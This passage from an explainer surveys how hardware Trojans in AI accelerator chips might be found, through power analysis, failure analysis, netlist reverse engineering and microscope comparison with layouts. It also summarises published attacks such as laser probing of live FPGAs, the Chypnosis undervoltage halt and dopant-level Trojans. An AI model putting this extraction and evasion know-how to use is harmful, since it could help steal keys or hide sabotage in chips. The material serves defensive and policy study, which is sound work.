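The Trojan's signal is over a million times smaller than the normal variation between chips. Recording more traces doesn't solve this, because averaging removes measurement noise but not that variation. The assumption of equal power also makes detection look easier than it is, since a dormant Trojan switches less often than the circuits around it.

Measuring one region at a time helps because the Trojan makes up a larger share of a small region. A probe close to the chip picks up mostly the circuits beneath it, and the examiner can also run a program on one core while the others are idle. Comparing a region with identical regions on the same chip also reduces the variation, because they were made together. The table assumes that it falls from 5% to 1%.

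| Gates measured together | Trojan's share of the power | Signal-to-noise ratio, 5% variation | Signal-to-noise ratio, 1% variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion (whole chip) | 0.000003% | 0.0000006 | 0.000003 |
| 1 million | 0.03% | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 3% | 0.6 | 3 |

Only the smallest regions give a usable signal, and there are a million of them. Measuring them all at one second each would take almost 12 days per chip. A signal-to-noise ratio of 3 would not be enough by itself, because about 1,350 clean regions would exceed it by chance. As with the t-test, the examiner would have to raise the threshold or measure the suspicious regions again on other chips.

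The regions are also much smaller than the coils of ordinary electromagnetic probes. At the density of a chip like Rubin, 10,000 gates fit in a square about 14 micrometres wide, while the coils are around 100 micrometres wide or larger. Optical probing through the back of the chip can resolve smaller areas, but it requires access to the bare silicon.

Comparing identical regions also fails if the attacker adds the same Trojan to every core. The examiner then needs a golden chip or an accurate simulation of one.

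## What does physical failure analysis reveal?

When a chip produces wrong results, its maker often wants to know the physical cause, because a fault in one manufacturing step can spoil thousands of other chips. A failure analysis laboratory looks for that cause. Its engineers know that the chip is bad, usually have its layout and netlist, and can often compare it with a good chip of the same type.

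A defect can be a few nanometres wide on a die a few centimetres across, and a cut in the wrong place can destroy the defect. Engineers therefore narrow down its location with software, testers and optical instruments before they cut into the chip, according to a roadmap for the field from ASM International, a society of materials engineers.

### From a failed test to a short list

The search starts with the test results. The circuit used earlier to explain factory tests was y = (a AND b) OR c, where w is the output of the AND gate. Suppose a chip fails the pattern 1, 1, 0 and passes the other three. That pattern detects a, b, w or y stuck at 0, but if y were stuck at 0, the chip would also fail 0, 0, 1. That leaves a, b and w, which no pattern can distinguish, because an AND gate with an input stuck at 0 behaves exactly like one with its output stuck at 0.

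Diagnosis software analyzes a whole chip's test failures and lists the wires that could explain them. Some of those wires may be long, and the real defect may not behave like any fault in the software's fault model. To find the defect, engineers then have to observe the inside of the chip while it runs the failing test.

### Light and heat through the back of the chip

Metal layers cover the transistors on the front of a chip, so engineers look from the back. Silicon is transparent to infrared light with wavelengths above about one micrometre. The background section of *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory*, a 2020 paper on reading data from chips, lists three main techniques that use this transparency: photon emission, laser stimulation and optical probing.

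A transistor occasionally emits a photon when it switches, but so rarely that the chip has to repeat the same operations many times while a camera collects the light. A spot that glows on a faulty chip but not on a good one suggests that current is flowing where it shouldn't. In laser stimulation, engineers scan the chip with a laser and watch for changes in its resistance, voltage or current. A poor contact, for example, may react to the laser's heat differently from a good one.

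Optical probing measures electrical signals inside the chip. The voltage on a transistor slightly changes how much laser light it reflects, so engineers can hold a beam on one transistor and record its voltage over time, averaged over many repetitions. They can also scan the beam across an area and keep only the changes at one frequency, which produces a map of everything there that switches at that frequency.

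In the example, the engineers could set *b* to 1 and *c* to 0 and switch *a* back and forth. If the transistor that sends *a* is switching but the one that receives it in the AND gate is not, the wire between them is probably broken. If both are switching, they test *b* and *w* in the same way.

Engineers can also find a fault with a thermal camera. They turn the failing operation on and off at a fixed rate and keep only the part of the camera's signal that rises and falls at that rate.

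None of these methods can pick out every transistor on a modern chip. ASM International puts the resolution limit for photon emission at about 240 nanometres. At Rubin's average density, a square of that width contains about a dozen transistors, so engineers need the layout to work out which could be responsible.

### Cutting into the suspect spot

A focused ion beam, a fine stream of charged atoms, can dig a trench next to the suspect wire and expose its side. An SEM image of this cross-section may show a gap in the wire, a particle between two wires or a contact that never reached its transistor. For smaller defects, engineers cut out a slice thin enough for electrons to pass through, then examine it in a transmission electron microscope.

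| Step | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from test results | Which modelled faults would explain the failures | Where along a wire the defect is, or whether it fits the model at all |
| Photon emission or heat imaging | Where the chip glows or warms unusually | Whether the defect is there or upstream |
| Laser stimulation | Which spot reacts unusually to the laser | What is physically wrong with it |
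| Optical probing | Whether a transistor has the expected signal | Why the signal is wrong |
| Cross-section and electron microscopy | The shape and material of the defect | Sometimes, how it got there |

The cross-section can help show why a GPU failed, which operators like ByteDance leave unresolved when they simply replace it. A particle in an insulating layer suggests an accident during manufacture, while a gap that has grown in a heavily used wire suggests wear. Sabotage is harder to recognise, since a deliberately thinned wire may look like an accident. Cutting open more chips would help, because a change to the mask should appear in the same place in every chip made with it.

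Ion beams can also reveal stored data. The beam charges exposed structures, and those that can drain the charge look different from those that can't. The security company IOActive (2025) used this effect to read the bits stored in the one-time-programmable memory of the RP2350, a small Raspberry Pi processor. Manufacturers often use this type of memory for settings and keys that should never change.

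### A dormant Trojan gives no starting point

All this work starts from a failed test, which engineers can repeat while they look for the cause. A chip with a dormant hardware Trojan passes its tests, so the diagnosis software has no failing pattern to analyze. The Trojan's gates may also switch so rarely that they hardly appear on a map of activity. An engineer could still cut a cross-section, but wouldn't know where to cut among billions of gates.

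If a Trojan activates and someone notices the damage, the laboratory can investigate it, provided it can make the Trojan activate again. In a test of its PowerVia technology, Intel hid deliberate errors in a chip without telling the debugging team, and the team found them. This is good evidence that engineers can trace errors they did not expect, but those errors were meant to be found, unlike a Trojan that activates only on a 64-bit trigger.

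The same instruments can locate a fault-free circuit if the examiner can activate it in a recognisable way. *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023) uses laser probing and heat imaging to find a particular sub-circuit so that analysts can focus on a small area. This would work for a chip's encryption unit, which an examiner can switch on at will, but not for a circuit whose trigger is unknown.

### Recovering an unknown circuit

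Without a symptom, the alternative is to look at everything. A failure analysis laboratory has most of the equipment needed to take a chip apart and reconstruct its netlist, which researchers call hardware reverse engineering. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on the subject and divided the recovery of a netlist from a chip into five stages:

1. **Sample preparation.** The engineers remove the package, using acid for plastic or milling off a metal lid. They often cut one chip in half to learn the material and thickness of each layer. They then etch, polish or bombard the layers away one at a time. The surface has to stay flat, and they have to stop before they damage the next layer.
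2. **Imaging.** An SEM photographs each layer as a grid of overlapping tiles. For metal layers, the engineers use a detector that separates metal from insulation, and for transistor gates one that shows the relief of the surface.
3. **Stitching and stacking.** Software uses the overlaps to join the tiles into one picture per layer, then lines up the layers.
4. **Segmentation.** Software marks the wires, the transistors and the vias, which are the vertical connections between layers. It can recognise standard cells by comparing them with reference pictures. If nobody has such pictures, it can look for patterns that repeat.
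5. **Netlist extraction.** Software follows the wires and vias from cell to cell and lists the gates and their connections.

The result contains no names, comments or boundaries between units. Other programs can group the gates into registers, look for familiar structures such as adders, and use a SAT solver to confirm a guess about what a block computes. But Karadağ and colleagues found no method except manual analysis by experts for the last step, which is working out what the recovered algorithm is for.

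An analyst with a complete netlist could still find a backdoor added by the designer, which comparing the chip with its layout would miss. Even without a reference file from the maker, the analyst could in principle notice a circuit that has no legitimate purpose.

### Errors in the recovered netlist

Mistakes in one stage carry over to the next. Uneven polishing leaves residue on one part of a layer and removes wires from another. The residue brightens or distorts the SEM image, so the software joins two separate wires, and the netlist contains a short circuit that the chip does not have. Engineers cannot restore a ruined layer, so perfect results require several samples of the same chip, as Karadağ and colleagues note.

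Some errors are easy to catch in the netlist. A missed wire may leave a gate with an unconnected input, and a false short may make two gates drive the same wire, which ordinary logic never does. Mistaking one standard cell for another is harder to catch, because the result can look like a sensible circuit. Almost all netlist analysis algorithms assume the netlist has no errors.

Recognising the metal wires is a large part of the problem, and chips differ so much that software trained on one often fails on another. In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) adapted Segment Anything Model 2, Meta's general program for outlining objects in pictures. They trained and tested it on images of 48 metal layers from 14 chips, with structures from about 20 to 200 nanometres. Without this training, Meta's model made errors on 75.6% of wires.

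Gehrmann and colleagues counted electrical errors (broken wires, shorts between two wires, invented wires and missed wires) instead of wrong pixels. They did this because a wire can be slightly too wide without any effect, while a few wrong pixels can connect it to its neighbour. They also penalised electrical errors during training.

SEM images are often 10,000 pixels wide, and shrinking them to the 1,024 that the model accepts can merge neighbouring wires. Cutting them into small pieces avoids this, but the model then falsely detected wires in pieces that showed only background. SAMSEM therefore processes each image both ways and keeps the better result for each piece.

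| Method | Errors per 100 wires, chips used in training | Errors per 100 wires, other chips |
|---|---|---|
| SAMSEM | 0.72 | 5.53 |
| SAMIC, an earlier adaptation of Meta's model | 5.98 | 27.16 |
| U-Net, a standard network for outlining objects | 4.44 | 44.90 |
| Method by Rothaug and colleagues, which needs no labelled examples | 14.69 | 22.25 |

The largest gain is on unfamiliar chips, which an inspector would usually face. U-Net was second best on the chips used in training and worst of the four on the others. Rothaug and colleagues' method had an advantage in the last column because it had trained on unlabelled images of those chips. The penalty for electrical errors cut SAMSEM's error rate from 0.88% to 0.72% on familiar chips but raised it slightly, from 5.21% to 5.53%, on unfamiliar ones.

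A final version of SAMSEM, trained on all 14 chips, made errors on 0.62% of wires in images outside its training data. If a signal passes through ten wires between two gates, and each wire has an independent 0.62% chance of an error, about 6% of such connections would be wrong. At an error rate of 5.53%, about 43% would be wrong. A billion wires would contain about 6 million errors at the lower rate. SAMSEM is also not designed to recognise vias or standard cells.

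In practice the errors cluster, so the results are somewhat better than they would be if the errors were independent. On the unfamiliar chips, 12 of the 66 images contained almost half of the errors or more. Some of these images showed layers where polishing had mistakenly removed wires or vias. On the familiar chips, 92 of the 263 errors were in one image, which did not line up with its answer key. The team did not have the chips' design files, so it made the answer keys partly with software and checked them by hand. In rare cases, even a person couldn't tell whether two wires were connected.

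### What the public research covers

Most published work uses chips much older than AI accelerators. NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell GPUs both use FinFETs, transistors that have a raised, fin-shaped channel and came into use around 2012. Only four papers in Karadağ and colleagues' review examined chips with FinFETs, though the true number may be higher because another 39 did not disclose the process node. No paper in the review examined gate-all-around transistors, the generation that followed around 2022.

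The results are also hard to check. Karadağ and colleagues reviewed 187 papers, most of which published nothing to test. They found 30 published sets of software, images or data and spent at least six hours on each. They reproduced the key results of seven papers. That is 4% of all the papers, the review's headline figure, but 39% of the 18 papers with working tools and testable results. The other attempts failed mainly because images, netlists or scoring programs were missing, so the low count reflects how little of the work outsiders can verify and doesn't show that the remaining results are wrong.

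These numbers cover only public research. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and its main users are government agencies, defence contractors and specialised companies, which have reasons to keep their methods private. Chipmakers also examine newer chips than academics do. For example, two TSMC engineers and one from the instrument maker Thermo Fisher presented a search for a fault on TSMC's A16 process, which is newer than anything in the review (Ke, Tsai and Lin, 2025, in *Die Level Fault Isolation*). But finding one fault with the design files is a much smaller task than recovering the whole netlist without them.

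Karadağ and colleagues point out that a government agency cannot independently verify a contractor's findings if the tools and data are proprietary. But publishing such data is legally risky. Gehrmann and colleagues released their trained models but could not release the images of 13 of their 14 chips.

### Reading data from a live chip

Optical probing lets engineers check whether a signal is correct, so an attacker can also use it to read the signal. Most high-performance chips sit face down in their packages, so removing the lid exposes the back of the silicon to probing. Failure analysis laboratories around the world have the necessary instruments, according to *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021).

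Ordinary probing detects only voltages that change, but a variant called laser logic state imaging can read a bit that isn't changing. The examiner adds a small ripple to the chip's supply voltage. Transistors that are on pass the ripple and appear in the laser image, while those that are off stay dark. A register that holds 1 therefore looks different from one that holds 0.

A single image can cover many registers, but security proofs for masking usually assume that an attacker can probe only a limited number of wires at once. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* violates this assumption by taking snapshots of all the registers. A proof like those of *aLEAKator* would still be valid but would not apply to an attacker with this equipment.

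Many chips erase a key soon after using it, which leaves little time for a snapshot. *Chypnosis* (2025) describes an attack that gets around this by halting the chip. The attacker suddenly lowers the supply voltage to a level at which transistors can no longer switch but registers keep their contents. The voltage drops too fast for the chip's own sensors to trigger erasure, and the attacker then has unlimited time to read the data, as AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* acknowledges.

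A configuration file defines the circuit on an FPGA, and users often encrypt this file. *Leakback CRC* (Seifert, Paar and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to read its decrypted contents from AMD's 7-Series FPGAs. These chips regularly reread their decrypted configuration to check it for flipped bits, and the researchers used a laser to record the data during these checks. They reconstructed the complete netlist of the user's design without removing any of the chip's layers. They could not recover data that changes while the design runs, because the check skips it.

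This attack would not reveal an accelerator's circuits, which are fixed, but it might reveal the keys and model parameters, which are stored as data. The FPGAs in these attacks come from the 28 nm generation, whose transistors are much larger than those of a current GPU. On a chip as dense as Rubin, one laser spot would cover several transistors. A register bit also takes up several, perhaps 20 or more, so it may still be possible to read one, but these experiments don't establish that.

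### AMD's response

AMD published two bulletins about optical attacks on its 7-Series FPGAs in 2026. *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (February 2026) concerns the same self-check that Seifert and colleagues exploited, but credits a different team. *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (September 2026) describes how an attacker could read parts of a configuration as the chip loads them. AMD replied in both that such attacks are outside the chips' threat model. It advised customers to keep their systems physically secure and, in the second bulletin, to consider tamper-detecting enclosures or coatings that make the chip harder to open.

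In November AMD announced its Versal TR devices, which combine processors, programmable logic and AI circuits for use in equipment such as defence systems. Each has a second die full of sensors bonded to the back of the main one as a defence against physical attacks. According to AMD's press release, published in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, the chip will not start if someone removes or tampers with this die. AMD expects to deliver the first samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028.

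Nobody outside AMD can test the defence before then. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, AMD notes that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof and that the protection covers only specified attacks. The announcement does not change AMD's server processors, whose threat model still excludes physical attacks.

A shield like this would block a suspicious buyer's laser as well as an attacker's. If the chip won't start without its shield, the buyer can't remove the shield and probe the chip while it runs. The buyer could still take the chip apart, but would learn only about its structure.

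### Power lines and stacked dies in the way

New manufacturing processes are blocking access to the back of the chip for a different reason. Until recently, power reached the transistors from the front, through 15 or more layers of metal that also carried the signals. Backside power delivery moves the power lines to the back, which leaves more room for signals and wastes less power. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*, Samsung planned to introduce it with its 2 nm process and TSMC with A16. Intel's version is called PowerVia.

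The transistors then have metal on both sides, and the metal blocks light. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* states that laser probing and photon emission, the most important traditional methods, will no longer work on such chips. This makes optical attacks harder, but it also makes it harder for laboratories to find accidental defects.

Electron beams are the main replacement. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells the instruments, writes that the beam can pass through metal wiring, but *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points* states that probing a signal this way requires a direct line of sight. Engineers first have to cut a hole with an ion beam. The front of the chip has more than ten layers of metal, with most local wires at the bottom, so there are few places to cut without damaging something else. The chip also has to run in a vacuum, where it is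 hard to cool.

Heat still passes through the metal on the back of a chip with backside power. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) describes using a heat camera to locate a fault on a 2 nm chip of this kind, then a new method of removing the power lines to reach it. Delayering such a chip completely also requires removing metal from both sides.

Stacked dies cause similar trouble because one die hides another, and engineers may have to separate them before examining either. Taking a package apart can also expose connections that nobody expected an outsider to reach. In some of AMD's multi-die FPGAs, the dies exchange unencrypted configuration data over tiny contacts inside the package. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* warns that someone who disassembles the package can read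 the data at these contacts, and recommends a countermeasure.

As direct access gets harder, laboratories have to rely more on test circuits inside the chip. William Lo of NVIDIA argued for this at a meeting of failure analysts in November 2025, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis' *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (2026). Lo wants designers to plan for testing and probing earlier. This should help NVIDIA find defects in its own chips, but an outside examiner would gain much less because the maker controls access to those circuits, as it does with scan chains.

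## Can microscope images expose malicious changes?

An examiner who has a chip's layout file can look for a hardware Trojan without recovering the whole netlist. The layout gives the position and type of every standard cell, so software can check each cell in the microscope images against the layout. Nobody has to trace the wires or work out what the circuit does. A misread cell causes one false alarm or one missed change, whereas in a recovered netlist the same error can carry into every later step of the analysis.

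Comparing microscope images of a chip with its layout can expose tampering by the foundry or anyone else who handled the files or wafers, but not a designer's backdoor, because the comparison assumes that the layout is trustworthy.

### Forty hidden changes

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested whether microscope images can expose malicious changes, using four real chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm generations. A red team hid changes, and a blue team looked for them without knowing what or where they were. The researchers had both the chips and their layouts because Thorben Moos had designed the chips during doctoral research. They couldn't alter a finished chip, so Moos altered the layout files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains. This creates the same mismatch between chip and layout as altering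 the chip would.

This method left the dust and noise in the images unchanged. An earlier paper by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, used a weaker test, simulating Trojans by editing microscope images of a smart-card chip.

Each of the four layouts contained ten changes. Four of the changes imitated an added cell: the file listed a filler cell, a blank piece that plugs a gap between working cells, where the chip had a working cell. The other six imitated a swap between two working cells of the same size, such as a NAND gate and a NOR gate. Altogether, the red team changed 40 of 3,410,580 cells, or about one in 85,000.

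The blue team worked as follows:

1. Mill and etch away the silicon from the back of the chip. The cells are in the lowest layer, so this exposes them without removing the metal layers above.
2. Photograph the surface with an SEM and stitch the tiles into one picture.
3. Line up the picture with the layout. The software has to mirror the picture, because the microscope views the chip from behind, and correct a slight distortion from joining the tiles.
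4. Cut out the image of each cell at the position given in the layout.
5. If the layout lists a filler cell, look for contacts, the vertical connections between the transistors and the wires above. They appear as bright dots, and a filler cell shouldn't have any.
6. If the layout lists a working cell, compare its image with a reference image for that type of cell. Because some types look similar, a further comparison uses only the pattern of contacts.

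| Process node | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The team also raised 517 false alarms, 161 of them caused by debris or dust, so about one flagged cell in 15 was a real change, and one in 52 on the 28 nm chip. This many false alarms is manageable because someone only has to look at a few hundred small pictures. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told the trade fair COMPAMED that sorting out the false alarms by hand was quick on the three larger chips.

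Imaging only one to two square millimetres per chip took 146 hours in total, and running the detection software took another 14 hours. Imaging time depends heavily on the level of detail. For a chip 1.5 millimetres square, Vashistha and colleagues give times from 6 seconds at the coarsest setting to 265 hours at the finest. The fastest images are too blurred to show changes.

With only three of six such changes missed, the sample is too small to give a reliable miss rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%. The red team also placed its changes at random, which a real attacker wouldn't do. An attacker who knew which swaps were hardest to spot could use only those. A Trojan that needed three swapped cells could then escape detection more often than the one time in eight expected if each swap had an independent 50% chance of escaping.

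### Poor images or look-alike cells

Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum hoped that better equipment would fix the problem. They note that on the 28 nm chip a single speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells, and that a clean room and a microscope made for imaging chips would help. But some types of cell might look so similar that a better picture would make no difference.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images in 2026 to distinguish between the two explanations. They reduced each cell to the positions of its contacts. They then overlaid up to 50 examples of each type of cell and kept only the contacts that appeared in most of them. This removes stray bright spots, because a spot in one image is unlikely to be in the same place in 25 others.

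They then compared types of cell that have the same width but different functions. The similarity score is the number of contacts that coincide, divided by the number of different contact positions in the two cells together. In their example, which uses two versions of an OR gate, one cell has 13 contacts, the other has 15, and 12 of them coincide:

12 / (13 + 15 − 12) = 12 / 16 = 0.75

A score of 1 means that the two contact patterns are identical. Five pairs of cells in the 28 nm library have this score, and the two cells in each pair give opposite outputs for the same inputs. Four pairs contain an inverter, which outputs the opposite of its input, and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The fifth contains an XOR gate and an XNOR gate. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries have one pair each with this score, and the 65 nm library has none.

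A sharper image of the contacts can't distinguish the two members of these pairs. Some pairs may differ slightly in other features, but Dorschel and colleagues are unsure whether those differences would help in practice. Exposing the lowest metal layer would help with certain pairs, though the researchers expect the XOR and XNOR gates of the 90 nm library to differ little or not at all in that layer.

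The same contact patterns nevertheless revealed every replaced cell in the original challenge, including the three that the blue team had missed. Part of the improvement comes from a better decision rule. The 2023 software flagged a cell if it was a poor fit for its listed type, while the new software flags a cell if another type fits better. A speck of dust makes a cell fit every type worse, so it seldom causes a false alarm under the new rule.

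| Process node | Average similarity of two cells | Identical pairs | Replaced cells found, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2026 | False alarms for replaced cells, 2023 | False alarms for replaced cells, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 343 | 91 |

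The method can find every change despite being unable to tell five pairs of cells apart, apparently because the red team didn't use those pairs. When two cell types look identical, the software can either flag every cell of both types or let them all pass. The XOR and XNOR types in the fifth pair account for 5,727 cells on the 28 nm chip, so flagging them all would have caused far more than the 91 false alarms recorded. The software must therefore have let them pass. The three misses in 2023 came from noisy images and the software that read them, and better software solved the problem. The look-alike pairs are a separate weakness that the 2023 test did not cover.

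Dorschel and colleagues measured that weakness by treating every cell of the most similar types as if someone had swapped it. At 28 nm, their method missed most swaps within the five identical pairs but was much more reliable from the sixth pair onwards. At 65 nm, where no pairs are identical, it still missed about half of the swaps in two of the ten most similar pairs. The software mistakes bright artefacts in that chip's images for contacts, which explains both these misses and the 5,000 false alarms. The older method, which compares whole pictures, worked better on these images, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both.

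They expect look-alike cells to become more common as transistors shrink. This is plausible because denser cells leave less room for variety, but the evidence is limited. They examined only one library per generation, and the average similarity barely changed between 90 and 40 nm, then jumped at 28 nm. AI accelerators use much newer processes than any of these.

Dorschel and colleagues also showed that swapping a few look-alike cells in layouts of a small open-source processor could disable the checks that protect privileged data, although they never had the altered design manufactured.

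Factory tests partly cover this gap. An inverted gate gives the wrong output for every input, unlike a Trojan with a rare trigger. If someone swapped the AND gate for a NAND gate in the earlier circuit y = (a AND b) OR c, the test pattern 1, 1, 0 would give 0 instead of 1, and the chip would fail. But several swaps can mask one another, and Dorschel and colleagues expect well-chosen swaps to be hard for many functional tests to detect. The results are also weak evidence if the suspected foundry runs the tests.

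### Designing without the look-alikes

The simplest remedy is for designers to tell their synthesis software not to use the problem cells, since most logic functions can be built in several ways. Dorschel and colleagues excluded all nine cell types in the five identical pairs from a 28 nm design. Area grew by 0.013% and power by 0.022%, and timing changed by 0.047%.

The foundry could still use the excluded cells in an attack, but an examiner could spot the replacement because no cell left in the design looks exactly like them. A design company with access to the foundry's library files can find the look-alikes from the contact positions, without taking a chip apart, and only has to do this once for each library. Dorschel and colleagues also want foundries to require that no two types of cell have the same contact pattern.

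All of this has to happen before manufacture. A buyer inspecting an existing accelerator can't remove its look-alikes, but could count them to learn how many places the comparison leaves unchecked.

### Changes that leave the shapes intact

A foundry can also change a transistor's doping, the impurities added to its silicon, without changing its outline. Some dopants add free electrons (n-type silicon), and others create gaps that behave like positive charges (p-type silicon). The wrong type in the wrong place may leave a transistor permanently on or off.

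In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014, extending a 2013 paper), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues used this principle to sabotage two security circuits, one of them derived from Intel's random-number generator. They added no gates and moved no wires, so comparing the shapes in the wiring layers with the layout or with a golden chip reveals nothing. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reports that such Trojans can also get past a conventional built-in self-test.

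Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) found in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that microscope images can show the type of dopant, which Becker and colleagues had assumed was impossible. Their method uses passive voltage contrast, the charging effect that IOActive used to read stored bits. At suitable settings, the microscope's beam knocks more electrons out of the surface than it brings in. A contact connected to a large conducting region can replace the lost electrons and stays bright, while one connected to a small region becomes positively charged and looks dark. The size of the region depends on the type of dopant under the contact and the type of silicon around it.

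A test chip from the 180 nm generation had 100 cells whose functions depended only on their doping. Each of the four doping combinations had a different brightness in scanning electron microscope (SEM) images, but the differences were hardly visible under an optical microscope.

Imaging the contacts takes considerable work. Engineers have to remove every metal layer to expose them from the front. Sugawara and colleagues also needed up to four times the magnification that a metal layer requires, which can increase the number of images by a factor of 16. They estimate that an encryption circuit of 15,000 gates takes 77 images at the lower magnification, which means up to 1,232 at the higher one. At the same rate, a die five millimetres square made in a 180 nm process would take about 5,000 images at the lower magnification and up to 80,000 at the higher one, even if the images didn't overlap.

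*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* describes such imaging as possible in theory but extremely difficult for large designs in advanced processes. The experiment on the 180 nm chip doesn't show how difficult it would be on an accelerator, whose transistors are much smaller and have a different shape. Dorschel and colleagues recommend dopant-sensitive imaging as an extra step where the assurance is worth the money.

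Vashistha and colleagues list changes that ordinary images taken from the back of the chip should reveal, including one doping change that splits a region into two types. But they tested their method by drawing changes into the images, so their results don't show that a real change of this kind would be visible.

### Which changes a clean comparison rules out

If the software finds no mismatch, or an engineer has checked and dismissed every alarm, that is good evidence that the cells on the examined chip have the types and positions given in the layout, except where two types look alike. How much more it establishes depends on which layers the examiner imaged.

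| Change | Where it would show | Result of comparing cells from the back |
|---|---|---|
| Working cell in place of a filler cell | Contacts | Puschner and colleagues found all 16 |
| Cell swapped for one with a different pattern | Contacts | Puschner and colleagues found 21 of 24, and Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 |
| Cell swapped for one with the same pattern | Possibly in other features of the cell | Not reliably detectable |
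| Wire moved, cut or thinned | Metal layers | Not checked |
| Different dopant in an existing transistor | Brightness of the exposed contacts | Not checked, because the shapes stay the same |
| Backdoor added by the designer | Nowhere, because the layout contains it too | Passes as correct |

Checking only the cells leaves a large gap because it omits the metal layers. A foundry could reconnect existing cells, or thin a wire so that it burns out early, without changing the cells themselves. Finding such changes requires delayering the chip and comparing each metal layer with the layout. An added working circuit is easier to detect because its gates take up space, and Becker considers added cells the most likely form of Trojan.

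The comparison can also miss a change that the foundry made in the same way to every cell of one type. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, the data set that the Bochum team released, contains only the outlines of the cells and anonymous labels for their types. Dorschel and colleagues therefore built their reference patterns from images of the chip itself. This helps a maker keep the design secret, since the examiner needs no information about the wiring. But the reference patterns would contain the foundry's change too, so no cell would stand out. Reference patterns taken from the library's own design files would reveal the change, provided the foundry hadn't falsified those files as well.

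Another option is to compare the individual shapes inside the cells with the full layout. In *DEEP-LENS*, Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2026) trained a neural network to redraw these shapes from noisy SEM images. When they altered the layout pictures to simulate tampering, the network found about 91% of the added shapes and 97% of the deleted ones. Missing one added shape in eleven may be acceptable if a Trojan needs dozens of added shapes. The images covered only 0.024 square millimetres of one chip.

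A mismatch doesn't prove sabotage, either, because foundries routinely adjust layouts to increase the share of working chips. Vashistha and colleagues say these adjustments include rerouting wires, adding or removing contacts, and sometimes moving or resizing a cell. They assume that the foundry will tell the design company about the adjustments so that the examiner can allow for them. Because that list comes from the company under suspicion, the examiner should check that each listed change leaves the circuit's function intact.

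## Could a whole accelerator, or a whole shipment, be inspected?

Puschner and colleagues compared one or two square millimetres of each chip with its layout. NVIDIA's H100 die measures 814 square millimetres, and large customers buy thousands of these chips.

### One layer of one die

On the 28 nm chip, imaging 0.962 square millimetres took about 36 hours. At the same rate, a single microscope would need this long for an H100-sized die:

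36 hours × 814 / 0.962 ≈ 30,500 hours

That is three and a half years of continuous imaging just for the layer that contains the cells. The 28 nm chip also produced 360 false alarms, so the same density would give about 300,000. At ten seconds each, dismissing them would take one person about five months of eight-hour days.

With the improved software from Dorschel and colleagues, the estimate falls to about 91,000 alarms. On a laptop, that software took 20 hours to find the contacts in the 28 nm images and at most two and a half hours for each of the older chips. A whole die would take 17,000 laptop-hours, which is a modest job for a data centre, so the microscope limits how fast a die can be inspected.

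Newer manufacturing processes make all of this worse. If the contacts are half as far apart, the pixels have to be half as wide, so the same area needs four times as many pixels and the 30,500 hours become 122,000. False alarms also increase because there are more cells to check. The 2023 software raised about one per 4,000 cells at 28 nm, which would mean 2.5 million on an accelerator with 10 billion gates, even if the images were equally good. The images would probably be worse, because the channel of a modern transistor can be only 15 to 18 atoms wide, according to Technology Networks' *High-Resolution 3D Electron Microscopy Reveals “Mouse Bite” Defects in Semiconductors*.

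These estimates depend heavily on how long the electron beam stays on each pixel. In *Trojan Scanner*, Asadi lists imaging times for a 130 nm chip 1.5 millimetres square. With pixels about 10 nanometres wide, imaging takes from 9 hours at one microsecond per pixel to almost 31 days at 100 microseconds. For an H100-sized die, that range becomes 3,400 to 270,000 hours. A faster scan gives a noisier picture, which causes more false alarms, and checking them uses up some of the time saved.

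### More microscopes or less area

A hundred microscopes could finish 30,500 hours of imaging in 13 days. But a die fits into only one microscope at a time. The laboratory would have to cut the die into pieces, losing the cells along the cuts, or give each microscope a different chip and a different hundredth of the area to image. Using different chips works well if the foundry altered the masks, because every chip then contains the change. If only some chips are altered, the laboratory could miss the change by imaging the wrong part of each altered chip.

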